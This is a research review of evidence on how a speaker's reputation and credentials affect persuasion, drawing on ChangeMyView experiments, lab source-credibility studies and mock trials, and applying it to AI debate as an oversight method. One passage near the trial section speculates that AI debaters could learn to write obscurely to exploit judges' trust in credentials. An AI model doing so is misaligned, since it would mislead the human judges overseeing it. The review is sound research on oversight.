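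People who reply early plausibly differ from other challengers in ways that a control for vocabulary could miss. They may spend more time on the forum and be around to answer when the poster responds, and Tan and colleagues found that a moderate amount of back-and-forth is associated with success. They may also watch for topics they know well. *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness (2020)* used people's earlier activity on the forum to infer their beliefs, interests and personality traits, which improved predictions of who would persuade whom. Dambanemuya and colleagues found that a challenger's place in the network of replies was associated with success even among challengers who used similar words.

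Length of membership could also bias the estimate. The number of challengers per post grew during the forum's early years, so people who joined early would have lower past positions on average, and they have had longer to collect points. If those members were also unusually committed to careful argument, the effect of that care would be counted as an effect of their scores.

Even a slight difference of this kind could distort the estimate, because past position affects reputation so little. The published effect would appear if challengers whose average past position was ten places nearer the front succeeded only about 0.2 percentage points more often. If half of that gap came from their being more available or knowing the subject better, the true effect of ten reputation points would be about 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.1. A million debates can make the estimate very precise, but they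 don't correct this error. An experiment that hid some challengers' scores at random would avoid the problem.

The outcome measure also limits the claim, because a delta records only that a poster's view changed, and posters can change their views for bad reasons or give up a correct opinion. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia studied 3,051 debates on the forum and found that concessions and empathy predicted a change of view, while direct challenges predicted the opposite. Conceding that part of a poster's opinion is right may make them more willing to listen, but it adds no evidence against the rest.

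The study has no correct answers to compare with the deltas, so it can't show whether reputation led posters into mistakes. Some deference to reputation may be justified, because challengers choose their sides. But many opinions on the forum concern ethics or politics, where it is hard to say what counts as an accurate record.

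## ChangeMyView 2020–2021: the experiment that hid reputations

*Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) reports an experiment on the effect of reputation on ChangeMyView. From 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021, the researchers hid the delta totals of about half of the challengers who had them, chosen at random, and compared how often the two groups changed posters' minds.

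The experiment covered 19,965 people who had earned at least one delta. Manzoor and colleagues sorted them into seven bands by score, then gave each person within a band a 50 per cent chance of having their score hidden. Without the bands, chance could have put most of the few top scorers in the same group. The forum's moderators agreed to the study and let the researchers edit what appears beside usernames, but nobody asked the users. The forum's program restores a score whenever its owner earns another delta, so the researchers ran a script every minute to remove it again. They then calculated each person's success rate, the share of challenged posts whose authors awarded that person a delta.

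Random assignment serves the same purpose as the instrument and the text control in *Influence via Ethos*. On average, people with hidden scores should have been as skilled, as quick to reply and as good at valid argument as people with visible scores. Any difference in success should therefore come from whether the scores were visible, unless hiding them changed how people argued.

### No effect on average, opposite effects in the middle and at the top

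On average, hiding scores made almost no difference. It lowered success by 0.06 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.68, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. But 95 per cent of participants had fewer than ten points, so the average is weak evidence about anyone with a substantial reputation.

For the 844 people with moderate scores, from 10 to 39, hiding the score raised success by 1.2 percentage points, from about 1.4 to 2.6 per cent. That is a relative increase of 84 per cent. For the 229 people with 40 points or more, hiding the score lowered success by 2.3 points, from about 5.7 to 3.3 per cent, a relative fall of 41 per cent. The results for the seven bands were:

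| Score before the experiment | People | Change in success when hidden (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.1 | 0.56 |
| 10–19 | 581 | +1.2 | 0.04 |
| 20–29 | 188 | +1.1 | 0.24 |
| 30–39 | 75 | +1.6 | 0.32 |
| 40–49 | 58 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| 50–99 | 99 | −2.3 | 0.35 |
| 100 or more | 72 | −2.4 | 0.02 |

Manzoor and colleagues suggest that the sign changes because posters overlook a score below ten, count a score in the teens against a debater and count a score above 100 in the debater's favour, with opinion improving gradually in between. The estimates instead jump from +1.6 to −2.2 between the thirties and the forties, but those two bands are too small to show whether the change is sudden or gradual.

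A score in the teens counted against challengers, even though only about one scorer in twenty had ten points or more. Posters may have compared it with the higher scores they saw in other replies, since the 229 people with 40 points or more made 26 per cent of all the challenges in the experiment. A challenger with 14 points may look second-rate beside someone with 300, while one with no score gives the poster nothing to compare. Posters may also suspect a challenger with 14 points of arguing to collect more. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Its results do count against the idea that posters treat the score as a warning about persuasive skill, as a careful judge might, because they would then have been most wary of the top scorers.

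Manzoor and colleagues suggest that people with fewer than ten points may be unpersuasive whether or not their score is visible. But in the study's own totals, these challengers won deltas on 5.8 per cent of the posts they challenged, against 6.0 per cent for everyone in the experiment. It seems more likely that posters see little difference between a score of two and no score at all.

### Scores and scrutiny

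Manzoor and colleagues also looked at whether a visible score changed how hard posters tested an argument. Posters on the forum often quote a passage from a challenger and then dispute it. The researchers used these quotations to train a language model to recognise when a poster's paragraph counters a particular passage, even without quoting it. They then used the model to count how many passages posters countered in their first reply to each challenger. On test data, about 74 per cent of the rebuttals the model flagged were real, but it missed more than half of all rebuttals. The counts are therefore rough, although the errors should be similar whether scores were hidden or visible.

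When posters could see scores, they countered more of what low and moderate scorers wrote. They countered less of what top scorers wrote, but that difference was small enough to be chance. Manzoor and colleagues take this as a sign that posters mistrust people with unimpressive scores and cross-examine them unfairly, which could explain why moderate scorers did better with their scores hidden.

The low scorers are a problem for that explanation, because they also faced more rebuttals when their scores were visible but were no less successful. Some of the causation may also be reversed, since a poster who is already persuaded has little left to rebut. The researchers found no clear effect of visible scores on the quality of the rebuttals, which they measured by counting how many of a poster's own statements had support from a neighbouring statement.

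The finding about top scorers has weaker evidence than the one about moderate scorers, but if it is real, it matters more for oversight. Asking a challenger with 14 points extra questions may be unfair, but it can expose a bad argument, whereas asking a challenger with 300 points fewer questions would let mistakes through.

An exploratory analysis suggests that top scorers gained most from their reputation when they wrote at length. Among people with 100 points or more, the quarter who wrote the longest replies lost 6.5 percentage points more when their scores were hidden than the quarter who wrote the shortest. If the quarters were equal in size, the longest writers lost about 5.5 percentage points and the briefest lost nothing. This fits the idea that posters use a score as a shortcut. But only 72 people had 100 points or more, so each quarter contains about 18 people, about nine with hidden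 scores and nine with visible ones. People with 10 to 19 points showed no clear pattern of this kind. As in *Influence via Ethos*, challengers chose how long their replies were.

### How much weight the result can bear

The researchers divided scorers into low, moderate and high groups after looking at the results by band. Seven bands can be divided into three consecutive groups in fifteen ways, and a division that follows the rises and falls in the data will make the differences look more certain than they are. The p-values of 0.010 for moderate scorers and 0.043 for high scorers are not adjusted for this.

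The seven bands were fixed in advance, so it is fairer to test their results together. Combining the published p-values suggests that if hiding scores had no effect in any band, results this far from zero would occur in only about 2 per cent of experiments. This is reasonable evidence that visible scores matter for some people, provided the margins of error are accurate in such small bands. The evidence for the exact pattern is weaker. For high scorers, the data are compatible with a loss of between almost nothing and about 4.6 percentage points.

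The success rates also suggest a problem with the measure. Moderate scorers won deltas on 5.8 per cent of the posts they challenged, but the average success rate per person in that group was only about 2 per cent. The most likely reason is that the average includes people who challenged no posts during those ten weeks and counts their success as zero. The 19,965 people may be nearly everyone who had ever earned a delta, since challengers had won only about 36,000 deltas in total by October 2019. If the average does include inactive people, the outcome depends on whether people took part as well as on how well they argued. Someone who noticed that their 14 points had vanished and returned to earn them back would have raised the average without being more persuasive per post.

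Challengers in the two halves also replied to the same posts, so hiding one challenger's score could affect another's results, which statisticians call interference. Suppose Maya has 200 points, now hidden, and Tom has 150 points on display. If the poster would have given Maya a delta but gives it to Tom instead, Maya's half loses one and Tom's half gains one, so the gap between the halves overstates what Maya lost. Manzoor and colleagues assumed this didn't happen and left the correction to future work. Interference also means the experiment can't show what would happen if the forum hid everyone's score, because Tom would have no advantage over Maya.

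Finally, the forum shows nothing beside the name of someone who has never earned a delta, so a veteran with 200 points looked like a newcomer when the score was hidden. The experiment therefore compared a strong reputation with an apparent lack of one. For top scorers, this may make the effect larger than it would be if posters had known that some scores were missing. But usernames stayed visible, and regulars may have recognised the most famous challengers, which would make the effect smaller.

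### A larger experiment on another site

A bigger experiment gives some support to the idea that a visible identity can hurt as well as help. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports an 89-week experiment on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit, with data on nearly 350,000 comments. For each of more than 6,400 viewers, the site randomly showed or hid the username of a comment's author. Different people therefore saw the same comment with and without a name, so neither the quality of the argument nor the author's effort could explain a difference in votes.

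When names were shown, commenters who already had good reputations got more up-votes and those with poorer ones got more down-votes, according to MIT Sloan (2022), the business school where some of the researchers worked. Viewers also voted faster when they could see a name, which is consistent with using it as a shortcut.

The school's announcement also stated that identity explained up to 61 per cent of the variation in voting, which greatly overstates the result. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) re-ran the analysis in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* and explained where the percentage comes from. Even with names hidden, reputable commenters received more up-votes and fewer down-votes, presumably because people liked what they wrote. Showing names strengthened both links, and accounted for 28 per cent of the resulting link between reputation and up-votes and 61 per cent of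 the link with down-votes. The re-analysis found 26 and 60 per cent. The full models explained only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in votes.

Up-voting is much easier than changing one's mind, so these figures don't estimate how much a name matters in a debate. They still make the change of sign on ChangeMyView more believable.

### Reading the two ChangeMyView studies together

The experiment found a different effect of reputation from the earlier observational study. *Influence via Ethos* estimated that success rises by 31 per cent for every ten points of reputation. At that rate, hiding a score of 15 should lower its owner's success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, and hiding a score above 100 should lower it by at least 11. In the experiment, people with the lower score gained 1.2 percentage points when it was hidden, and those with scores above 100 lost 2.4. Leaving out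 inactive accounts would make that loss larger, but probably not large enough to match the observational estimate.

The two studies may have measured the effect of reputation for different people. An instrument reveals that effect only for those whose reputation it shifts, so Manzoor described the observational result as a "local" average. A habit of replying early can add many points only for someone who argues a lot, so the estimate may mainly reflect prolific challengers with high scores. These are the same kind of people whose scores helped them in the experiment.

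Both studies support the claim that displaying a high reputation score helps its owner persuade. The experiment also gives good reason to think that better arguments don't explain all of this advantage, which the observational study could not establish by controlling for the text. Neither a fixed gain per point nor the assumption that more reputation is always more persuasive holds up. In both studies, reputation also mattered more in long replies. The evidence for this is weak in each study, but because they agree, the idea is worth testing in an experiment that randomly assigns argument length.

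### From the forum to AI debate

Posters on ChangeMyView have publicly defended an opinion, so conceding to a challenger with 300 points may embarrass them less than conceding to an apparent beginner. This could explain part of the advantage of a high score. A judge with no public position to give up would not feel this pressure. Judges in AI debates can have opinions too, but they seem easier to persuade. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Those who began strongly confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one in a third of the debates, whereas a challenger on the forum wins a delta about one time in seventeen. AI debaters may also know less about their audience. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior beliefs but did not share them with the debaters, while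 a challenger on the forum can read the poster's reasons and tailor a reply to them.

Forum posters also have much more to read than a debate judge. The average discussion in the data of Tan and colleagues had 54 replies, and a poster has to decide which of them deserve attention. A high score may help a challenger partly by getting their argument read at all. That advantage disappears when a judge reads both debaters in full, as in the debates of Carro and colleagues, which had only three short turns a side. In a debate, Bob also has every reason to attack Alice's argument, however impressive her record is. On the forum, testing a challenger's argument is mostly up to the poster, so a poster who trusts a high score may leave the argument untested.

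Posters don't have to choose between challengers, and they don't always change their minds completely when they award a delta. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals from partial revisions and from concessions that leave the original view in place. A judge in AI debate, however, has to pick a side. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and the judge had to name the culprit. When the arguments seem about equally good, a slight preference for one speaker is enough to decide such a debate, although it might never persuade a poster to give up an opinion.

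The forum's numbers therefore can't predict how often a reputable debater would win an AI debate. In the experiment, a visible high score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7. With the same multiplier, a debater would win about 63 per cent of otherwise even debates. But the margin of error for that group runs from about 50 to 84 per cent, and it doesn't account for differences between the forum and AI debate.

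Like the observational study, the experiment has no correct answers to compare with the deltas. AI debate experiments, however, often use questions with known answers. The detective stories have a known culprit, and Rahman and colleagues took their COVID-19 statements from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. An experimenter could therefore give a high reputation score to the debater defending the false answer and count the extra mistakes judges make.

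In AI debate too, a visible record might change a verdict in either direction, even when the arguments are equally good on average. An experiment that mixes impressive and mediocre labels and reports only the average could therefore find no effect even if judges responded strongly to both, because the responses could cancel out. If the judge can see Alice's record but not Bob's, the judge may assume Bob is a novice, so a fair test of anonymity has to hide both records.

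The finding about scrutiny applies most directly to debates where the judge can ask questions. Rahman and colleagues let judges question either debater after each round. If a judge trusted Alice because of a label and directed every question to Bob, only Bob would challenge Alice's weakest claim. Researchers could detect this by counting the questions each debater receives, even when the label doesn't change the verdict.

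## Laboratory experiments on source expertise, effort and distraction

The ChangeMyView studies couldn't show whether the effort of reading explains why reputation seemed to matter more in long replies. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign a message's supposed author, the quality of its arguments and how much attention the reader can give it. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, mostly with students and a single, unopposed message. They study source credibility, which is how expert or trustworthy the audience believes the source to be. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of a debater's reputation.

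### Two models of persuasion

Most of this research draws on two models, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. In both models, people think through reasons only when they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on cues.

In the elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking about the arguments, and it ranges from none to a great deal. A judge who thinks a lot about the arguments follows the central route and responds mainly to the quality of the reasons, while one who thinks little follows the peripheral route and responds mainly to cues. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) explain that in this model a source can also affect how hard people think. In one experiment they describe, people examined arguments more carefully when a socially attractive source presented them, which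 made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. A debater's good reputation might therefore lead a judge to examine the arguments more carefully, although ChangeMyView posters seemed, if anything, to test top scorers less.

In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) describe the heuristic-systematic model, in which people want a certain level of confidence in a judgement and prefer to reach it with the least effort. Simple learned rules, such as "experts know best", provide some confidence with little effort. Suppose Alice's record alone makes a judge 70 per cent confident that the speed cameras worked. A judge who is content with 70 per cent can stop there, but one who wants 90 per cent has to read the crash figures, which takes time and the ability to follow them.

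The models differ on what happens to a cue once someone starts working through the reasons. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues lose influence as people think more about the reasons. In the heuristic-systematic model, people can process the cue and the reasons together. The reasons can override the cue when the two conflict, both can add to persuasion when they agree, or the cue can bias how the person interprets the reasons. The elaboration likelihood model also allows for biased thinking, so the models differ partly in emphasis. But if such bias is common, a judge who tries harder will not necessarily be less influenced by reputation.

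Chaiken (1980) first tested the heuristic-systematic model with a likeable or unlikeable speaker who gave either two arguments or six. Students who expected to later discuss the issue responded to the number of arguments, while the others responded to the speaker's likeability. The test's weakness is that people can notice that a message contains six arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue.

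### Expertise against argument quality

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by giving every message eight arguments and varying their quality. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that called for a comprehensive exam before graduation. The strong version cited statistics, for example that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

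The researchers told half the students that the recording came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and the other half that a class at a local high school had written the report. They also varied the students' personal stake. Half learned that the university might adopt the proposals the following year, in time to affect them, and half that any change was ten years away. Crossing the three variables produced eight groups of about 18 students each. This table gives their average agreement with the proposal, where zero is the overall average and one unit is roughly a standard deviation:

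| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, strong arguments raised students' agreement by about 1.1 units on average, and an expert source raised it by only 0.1. When it would not affect them, the expert source raised agreement by 0.7 units and strong arguments by 0.3. In that condition, experts with weak arguments were slightly more persuasive than high-school pupils with strong ones, though in groups this small the gap could easily be chance. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, where sports celebrities swayed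 readers more when readers had little interest in the product.

The 1981 result is less secure than its fame suggests. The finding that expertise mattered less to students with a personal stake was barely significant at p < 0.05. The credential also raised students' ratings of the source's qualifications only slightly, from 5.7 for the non-expert to 6.8 for the expert on an 11-point scale. The quality of the arguments changed those ratings much more, from 4.9 with weak arguments to 7.6 with strong ones. Judges in AI debate may likewise infer a debater's expertise mostly from the transcript, even when they can see the debater's name.

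Argument quality in these experiments is also different from argument validity. Petty and colleagues chose the strong arguments by testing which ones prompted favourable thoughts in students. One of these, that exams had reversed falling scores elsewhere, is a before-and-after comparison like Alice's claim that crashes fell by 30 per cent after the cameras went up, and it may have the same flaw. The experiment shows that students with a stake in the outcome preferred arguments that seem good on reflection. It can't show whether they would notice that an impressive statistic fails to support its conclusion.

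### When credibility colours the arguments

A judge who reads carefully may still interpret the arguments in the reputable debater's favour. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) tested this with a 450-word description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants were told that they were among a few people whose opinions would count heavily and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others were told that they were among many, that individual opinions hardly mattered and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. Combining the two sources, three kinds of argument and two sets of instructions gave twelve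 conditions.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that participants with little reason to care followed the source regardless of the arguments. Those who thought their opinions mattered responded to clearly strong or weak arguments. When the source and the arguments pointed in opposite directions, only the arguments affected these participants' attitudes, but when the two agreed, both had an effect.

The result was different when the arguments were ambiguous. Motivated participants still thought about the arguments, but their thoughts about the machine were more favourable when they believed the description came from *Consumer Reports* than when they believed it came from Kmart. The source also affected their attitudes directly, so they counted it twice, once as a reason to believe the conclusion and again as a reason to interpret the evidence favourably. Bayes' rule justifies some extra trust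 in a credible source that chose what to recommend, but it doesn't justify counting the same credibility twice.

This bias would also be hard to detect from a judge's explanation. Suppose Alice replies that drivers slowed down everywhere, and the judge accepts this because she is a known expert. The judge could explain the verdict entirely by citing driver behaviour and sincerely believe that Alice's reputation did not affect it.

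*The role of mood and message ambiguity in the interplay of heuristic and systematic processing* (1994) reports a similar effect in an experiment on mood. Students in a happy or sad mood read a message from a highly credible source. Psychologists expect sad people to examine messages more closely. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' attitudes more than the happy students', and it biased the sad students' thoughts about the message.

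Motivation seems to help people judge how reliable a cue is. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which students learned that 80 per cent of their peers supported or opposed a new exam, according to a poll of either 10 or 1,000 people. Students whom the exam would affect gave the larger poll more weight, while the others gave both polls the same weight. An indifferent judge might similarly give a debater's record of nine wins in ten debates as much weight as a record of 900 wins in 1,000.

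Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that even readers with little at stake worked through a message when its content clashed with what a cue had led them to expect. In an AI debate, an opponent's rebuttal could create such a clash by showing that the supposed expert has made an elementary mistake. The judge would still have to understand enough of the rebuttal to notice the clash.

### Distraction and the single-route theory

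Kruglanski and Thompson argue that reasons and credentials persuade in the same way. In their theory, the unimodel, both are evidence that people combine with rules they already believe. For example, someone who believes governments should ban whatever damages the ozone layer will treat the fact that freon damages it as a reason to ban freon, and someone who believes experts are usually right will treat an environmental expert's support for a ban as a reason too. How much either persuades depends on how relevant it seems, how hard it is to process, when it appears and how much effort the audience makes.

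This theory offers another explanation for the 1981 results. The credential was short and came before the long arguments, so students with no stake may have used it because it was easy to process, rather than because it described the source. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 prominent studies from the two older research programmes and found that the cue was always easier to process than the arguments, and that the arguments never came first.

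To separate length from content, the researchers gave students at the University of Maryland a one-page résumé of a "Mr Whittaker", followed by his letter in favour of a comprehensive exam. The résumé showed either relevant work on university curricula or work on physical education for schoolchildren. The letter always contained the same mixture of weak and strong arguments. In the first study, with about 100 students, expertise clearly affected only those who might have to take the exam. On a scale from −4 to 4, these students rated the exam 0.22 when the author was an expert and −0.95 when he was not. Expertise therefore had a larger effect when students had more at stake, the reverse of the 1981 result.

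Their third study combined expertise with distraction. About 125 students, all of whom might have to take the exam, read either the full résumé or a two-sentence summary of about 50 words. Half of them had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. Their average ratings of the exam, on the same scale, were:

| Credential | Task while reading | Non-expert source | Expert source | Expert's advantage |
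|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | None | −0.52 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Two sentences | Remember a number | −0.78 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| One page | None | −1.05 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| One page | Remember a number | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.08 |

With the short credential, the expert's advantage was larger among distracted students, but the increase could easily have been chance. The safer conclusion is that a short credential still works on a distracted reader. With the long résumé, distraction reversed the expert's advantage. A second study, which used only the long résumé, had found a smaller reversal that could have been chance. These reversals don't fit the unimodel neatly. It predicts that distracted readers will miss the point of a long résumé, which should make the two sources equally persuasive, not give the non-expert an advantage.

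Cognitive load can still make reputation matter more by reducing the effect of argument quality. Kruglanski and Thompson cite an experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) in which distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. If load narrows the gap between good and bad arguments but judges still take in a short credential, more of their decisions will depend on the credential. None of these experiments varied load, expertise and argument quality together, so this conclusion combines results from separate studies.

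The unimodel's fourth study left out the source. It gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and varied the quality of each set. Among students with little at stake, strong rather than weak short arguments raised approval of the exam from 0.93 to 2.20, while the quality of the long ones made almost no difference. Among those with a high stake, the quality of the short arguments hardly mattered, but strong long ones raised approval from 0.33 to 1.94. A short argument at the start therefore has some of the same advantages as a credential.

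The results support the unimodel's claim that how hard information is to process matters more than whether it concerns the speaker or the subject. But they don't rule out the bias that Chaiken and Maheswaran found. Across distracted and undistracted students combined, the short credential had its effect by changing what students thought about the letter's arguments. An audience can therefore process a credential like any other evidence and still let it affect how they judge the other evidence.

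### The size of the effect and when the source appears

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 data sets covering 4,502 people. Immediately after the message, people who believed it came from a credible source agreed with it more than those who believed it came from a non-credible one, by 0.42 standard deviations on average. A typical person in the first group therefore agreed more than about 66 per cent of the second group did. When researchers asked again, about two weeks later on average, the difference had fallen to 0.23 standard deviations.

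The immediate effect depended strongly on what people already thought and knew:

| Audience | Low or moderate knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Existing opinion | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Many judges in AI debate will resemble the group with the largest effect, people who have no opinion on the question and know little about it. An effect of 0.75 means that a typical person who heard the credible source agreed with the message more strongly than about 77 per cent of those who heard the less credible one. The effect was similarly large, at 0.78, for people with no existing opinion who received the message only once, but fell to 0.53 when the message was repeated. The source's influence declines later, but that helps little if the judge votes as soon as the debate ends.

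The effect was no smaller, however, when the topic was personally relevant. Among people with an existing opinion, it was 0.31 in studies of low-relevance topics and 0.33 in studies of high-relevance ones. Among people without an opinion, it was 0.62 and 0.73, but only two datasets involved high relevance. This counts against a simple reading of the 1981 experiment, that people who care about the outcome are less swayed by credentials. But the studies differed in many other ways, and few of them varied argument strength, so a personal stake may still reduce the influence of credentials when the arguments are clearly good or bad.

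The average may also overstate the effect of an ordinary label, because Kumkale and colleagues excluded studies in which participants did not find the supposedly credible source more credible. That exclusion makes sense for measuring the effect of perceived credibility, but a debate judge may ignore or disbelieve a label. The analysis also covered only studies that measured attitudes at least twice, so it left out much of the research on credibility.

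The experiments that Kumkale and colleagues collected don't show that a source has less effect when people learn who wrote a message only after reading it, even though the source can't then influence their first reading. In one experiment with 80 people, the immediate effect was 0.82 when the source came afterwards and 0.64 when it came first. In another, it was 0.79 with the source afterwards, compared with 1.05 and 0.70 in two versions with the source first. A larger pair of experiments found very small effects in both orders, 0.14 with the source afterwards and 0.08 with it first. Another study found a much larger effect when the source came afterwards, but it is weak evidence because it had only 38 people.

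These comparisons have wide margins of error, so a modest reduction could have gone undetected. Still, a credential given after the argument can clearly persuade readers. Someone who has just read a difficult argument can use the author's name to settle any remaining doubt, and the name is also the last thing they learned.

### How well the findings replicate

Large replications have tested argument quality more thoroughly than expertise. Early research found that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. Many Labs 3, a replication project by Ebersole and colleagues (2016), repeated the test with 2,365 people. According to FORRT's entry on *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, participants found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but the project found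 no reliable sign that need for cognition affected how much argument strength mattered.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication's procedure might explain its failure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then revised the procedure and obtained the original pattern. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* tested the revised version again, at nine sites with 1,219 people. The pattern appeared again but was much weaker. The combination of need for cognition and argument quality explained only about 2 per cent of the variation beyond their separate effects. These results still support the idea that people who think more respond more to good arguments, but the difference seems smaller than the early experiments suggested.

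None of these tests varied the speaker's expertise, so they can't confirm that an interested judge relies less on it. Earlier research on whether a personal stake in the outcome makes people judge messages more impartially had "somewhat unstable results", according to *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation. The experiments on expertise used small groups, so their exact effect sizes are unreliable, even where several studies agree on the direction.

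### Four predictions for AI debate

The following predictions are based on results about a single unopposed message, but a debate judge hears two sides and must choose between them. An opponent could reduce the influence of a debater's credential by exposing a bad argument, or increase it by leaving the judge with two cases that seem equally good.

1. Cognitive load and time pressure will make reputation count for more relative to the arguments. The evidence is that distraction blunted the difference between strong and weak arguments in the 1976 experiment, while a two-sentence credential kept its effect in the third study by Kruglanski and Thompson. The ChangeMyView results on long replies point the same way. Moderate confidence is reasonable for load, as long as the credential is short enough to take in at a glance. Confidence should be lower for time pressure, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood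 list among the conditions that favour cues but which the distraction experiment didn't test.

2. High stakes will reduce the influence of reputation when one side's arguments are clearly better. This comes from the 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues, and the results for clear arguments in the answering-machine study support it. Confidence should be fairly low because the 1981 evidence was statistically weak and the meta-analysis found no general reduction. The students' stake was also an exam they might have to take themselves. Paying a judge for correct verdicts may not have the same effect.

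3. Motivated judges will still favour the more reputable debater when the arguments are ambiguous. Chaiken and Maheswaran found this with the answering machine, and the mood experiment and the short-credential results support it. This prediction deserves moderate confidence, and it matters a great deal for debate, since two skilled debaters can make a hard question look balanced even when one of them is wrong.

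4. Naming the debaters after the judge has read their arguments will weaken the effect of their reputations. The reason to expect this is that a name the judge doesn't yet know can't colour the first reading. But the before-and-after comparisons collected by Kumkale and colleagues don't show any weakening, so confidence should be low. A judge who learns the names before voting can still side with the better-known debater.

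## Expert witnesses and famous authors: credentials in trials and peer review

A trial with expert witnesses is one of the closest everyday equivalents of AI debate. Two experts give opposing evidence, and jurors who don't know the subject must decide which to believe. Peer review, in which researchers advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper, is less like a debate because nobody argues the other side. But its judges are specialists, so it can show whether knowing the subject stops people from relying on reputation.

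### Credentials and difficult testimony

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a fictional civil trial. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. Each juror then gave a verdict without discussing the case.

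The researchers varied the biochemist's credentials and the language of his testimony. In the strong-credentials condition, he had degrees from famous universities, taught at a similar one and had published 45 articles on cancer. In the modest-credentials condition, he had degrees from obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and had published much less. In the plain version of the testimony, he said that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice. In the difficult version, he spoke of tumour induction, hepatomegaly and lymphoid atrophy. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that both versions conveyed the same information. The epidemiologist always had strong credentials and used difficult language.

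| Biochemist's testimony | Biochemist's credentials | Jurors | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Difficult | Modest | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 12 | 83% | 70% |

When the biochemist's testimony was difficult, strong credentials raised the share of verdicts for the worker by 27 percentage points and the jurors' probability estimates by 47. When the testimony was plain, the biochemist did slightly better with modest credentials, but that difference could easily have been chance. Both main persuasion models predict that credentials will matter more when people can't work through the reasons.

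The verdicts are weaker evidence than the published statistics suggest. The group sizes and the total of 40 verdicts for the worker imply that, with difficult testimony, 11 of 12 jurors sided with the biochemist when he had strong credentials and 10 of 16 did when he had modest ones. If credentials made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 18 per cent of the time, yet Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001. The evidence for the contrast between difficult and plain testimony is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.04 from the same counts and below 0.001 from the probability estimates.

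Jurors averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz about the trial, where guessing would give 5, and scores didn't differ between conditions. Those who heard the difficult version therefore seem to have remembered about as much as the others, but they may have relied on credentials because they couldn't tell how much the facts proved.

The biochemist with strong credentials was more convincing when his testimony was hard to follow. Jurors put the probability that PCBs had caused the illness at 96 per cent after his difficult testimony and 53 per cent after his plain testimony. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expect an eminent scientist to use complex language and react badly when he doesn't. If AI debaters were trained on the verdicts of judges who react the same way, a debater with a good reputation could learn to write obscurely.

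### Later mock trials

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) cites earlier mock trials that found a similar link between difficulty and credentials. Complex language made jurors less likely to notice flaws in scientific evidence and more likely to judge experts by such things as their pay and how often they testified.

A much larger set of experiments found no consistent effect of credentials on verdicts. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, gave 1,853 people in three experiments an account of a murder trial in which an expert matched DNA on the victim's car to the defendant. The expert had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree. In the first two experiments, participants rated the expert with the doctorate as having more expertise but were not reliably more likely to convict. Across those two experiments,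 the doctorate multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by an estimated factor of about 1.04, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 1.3, so a large effect is unlikely in that trial.

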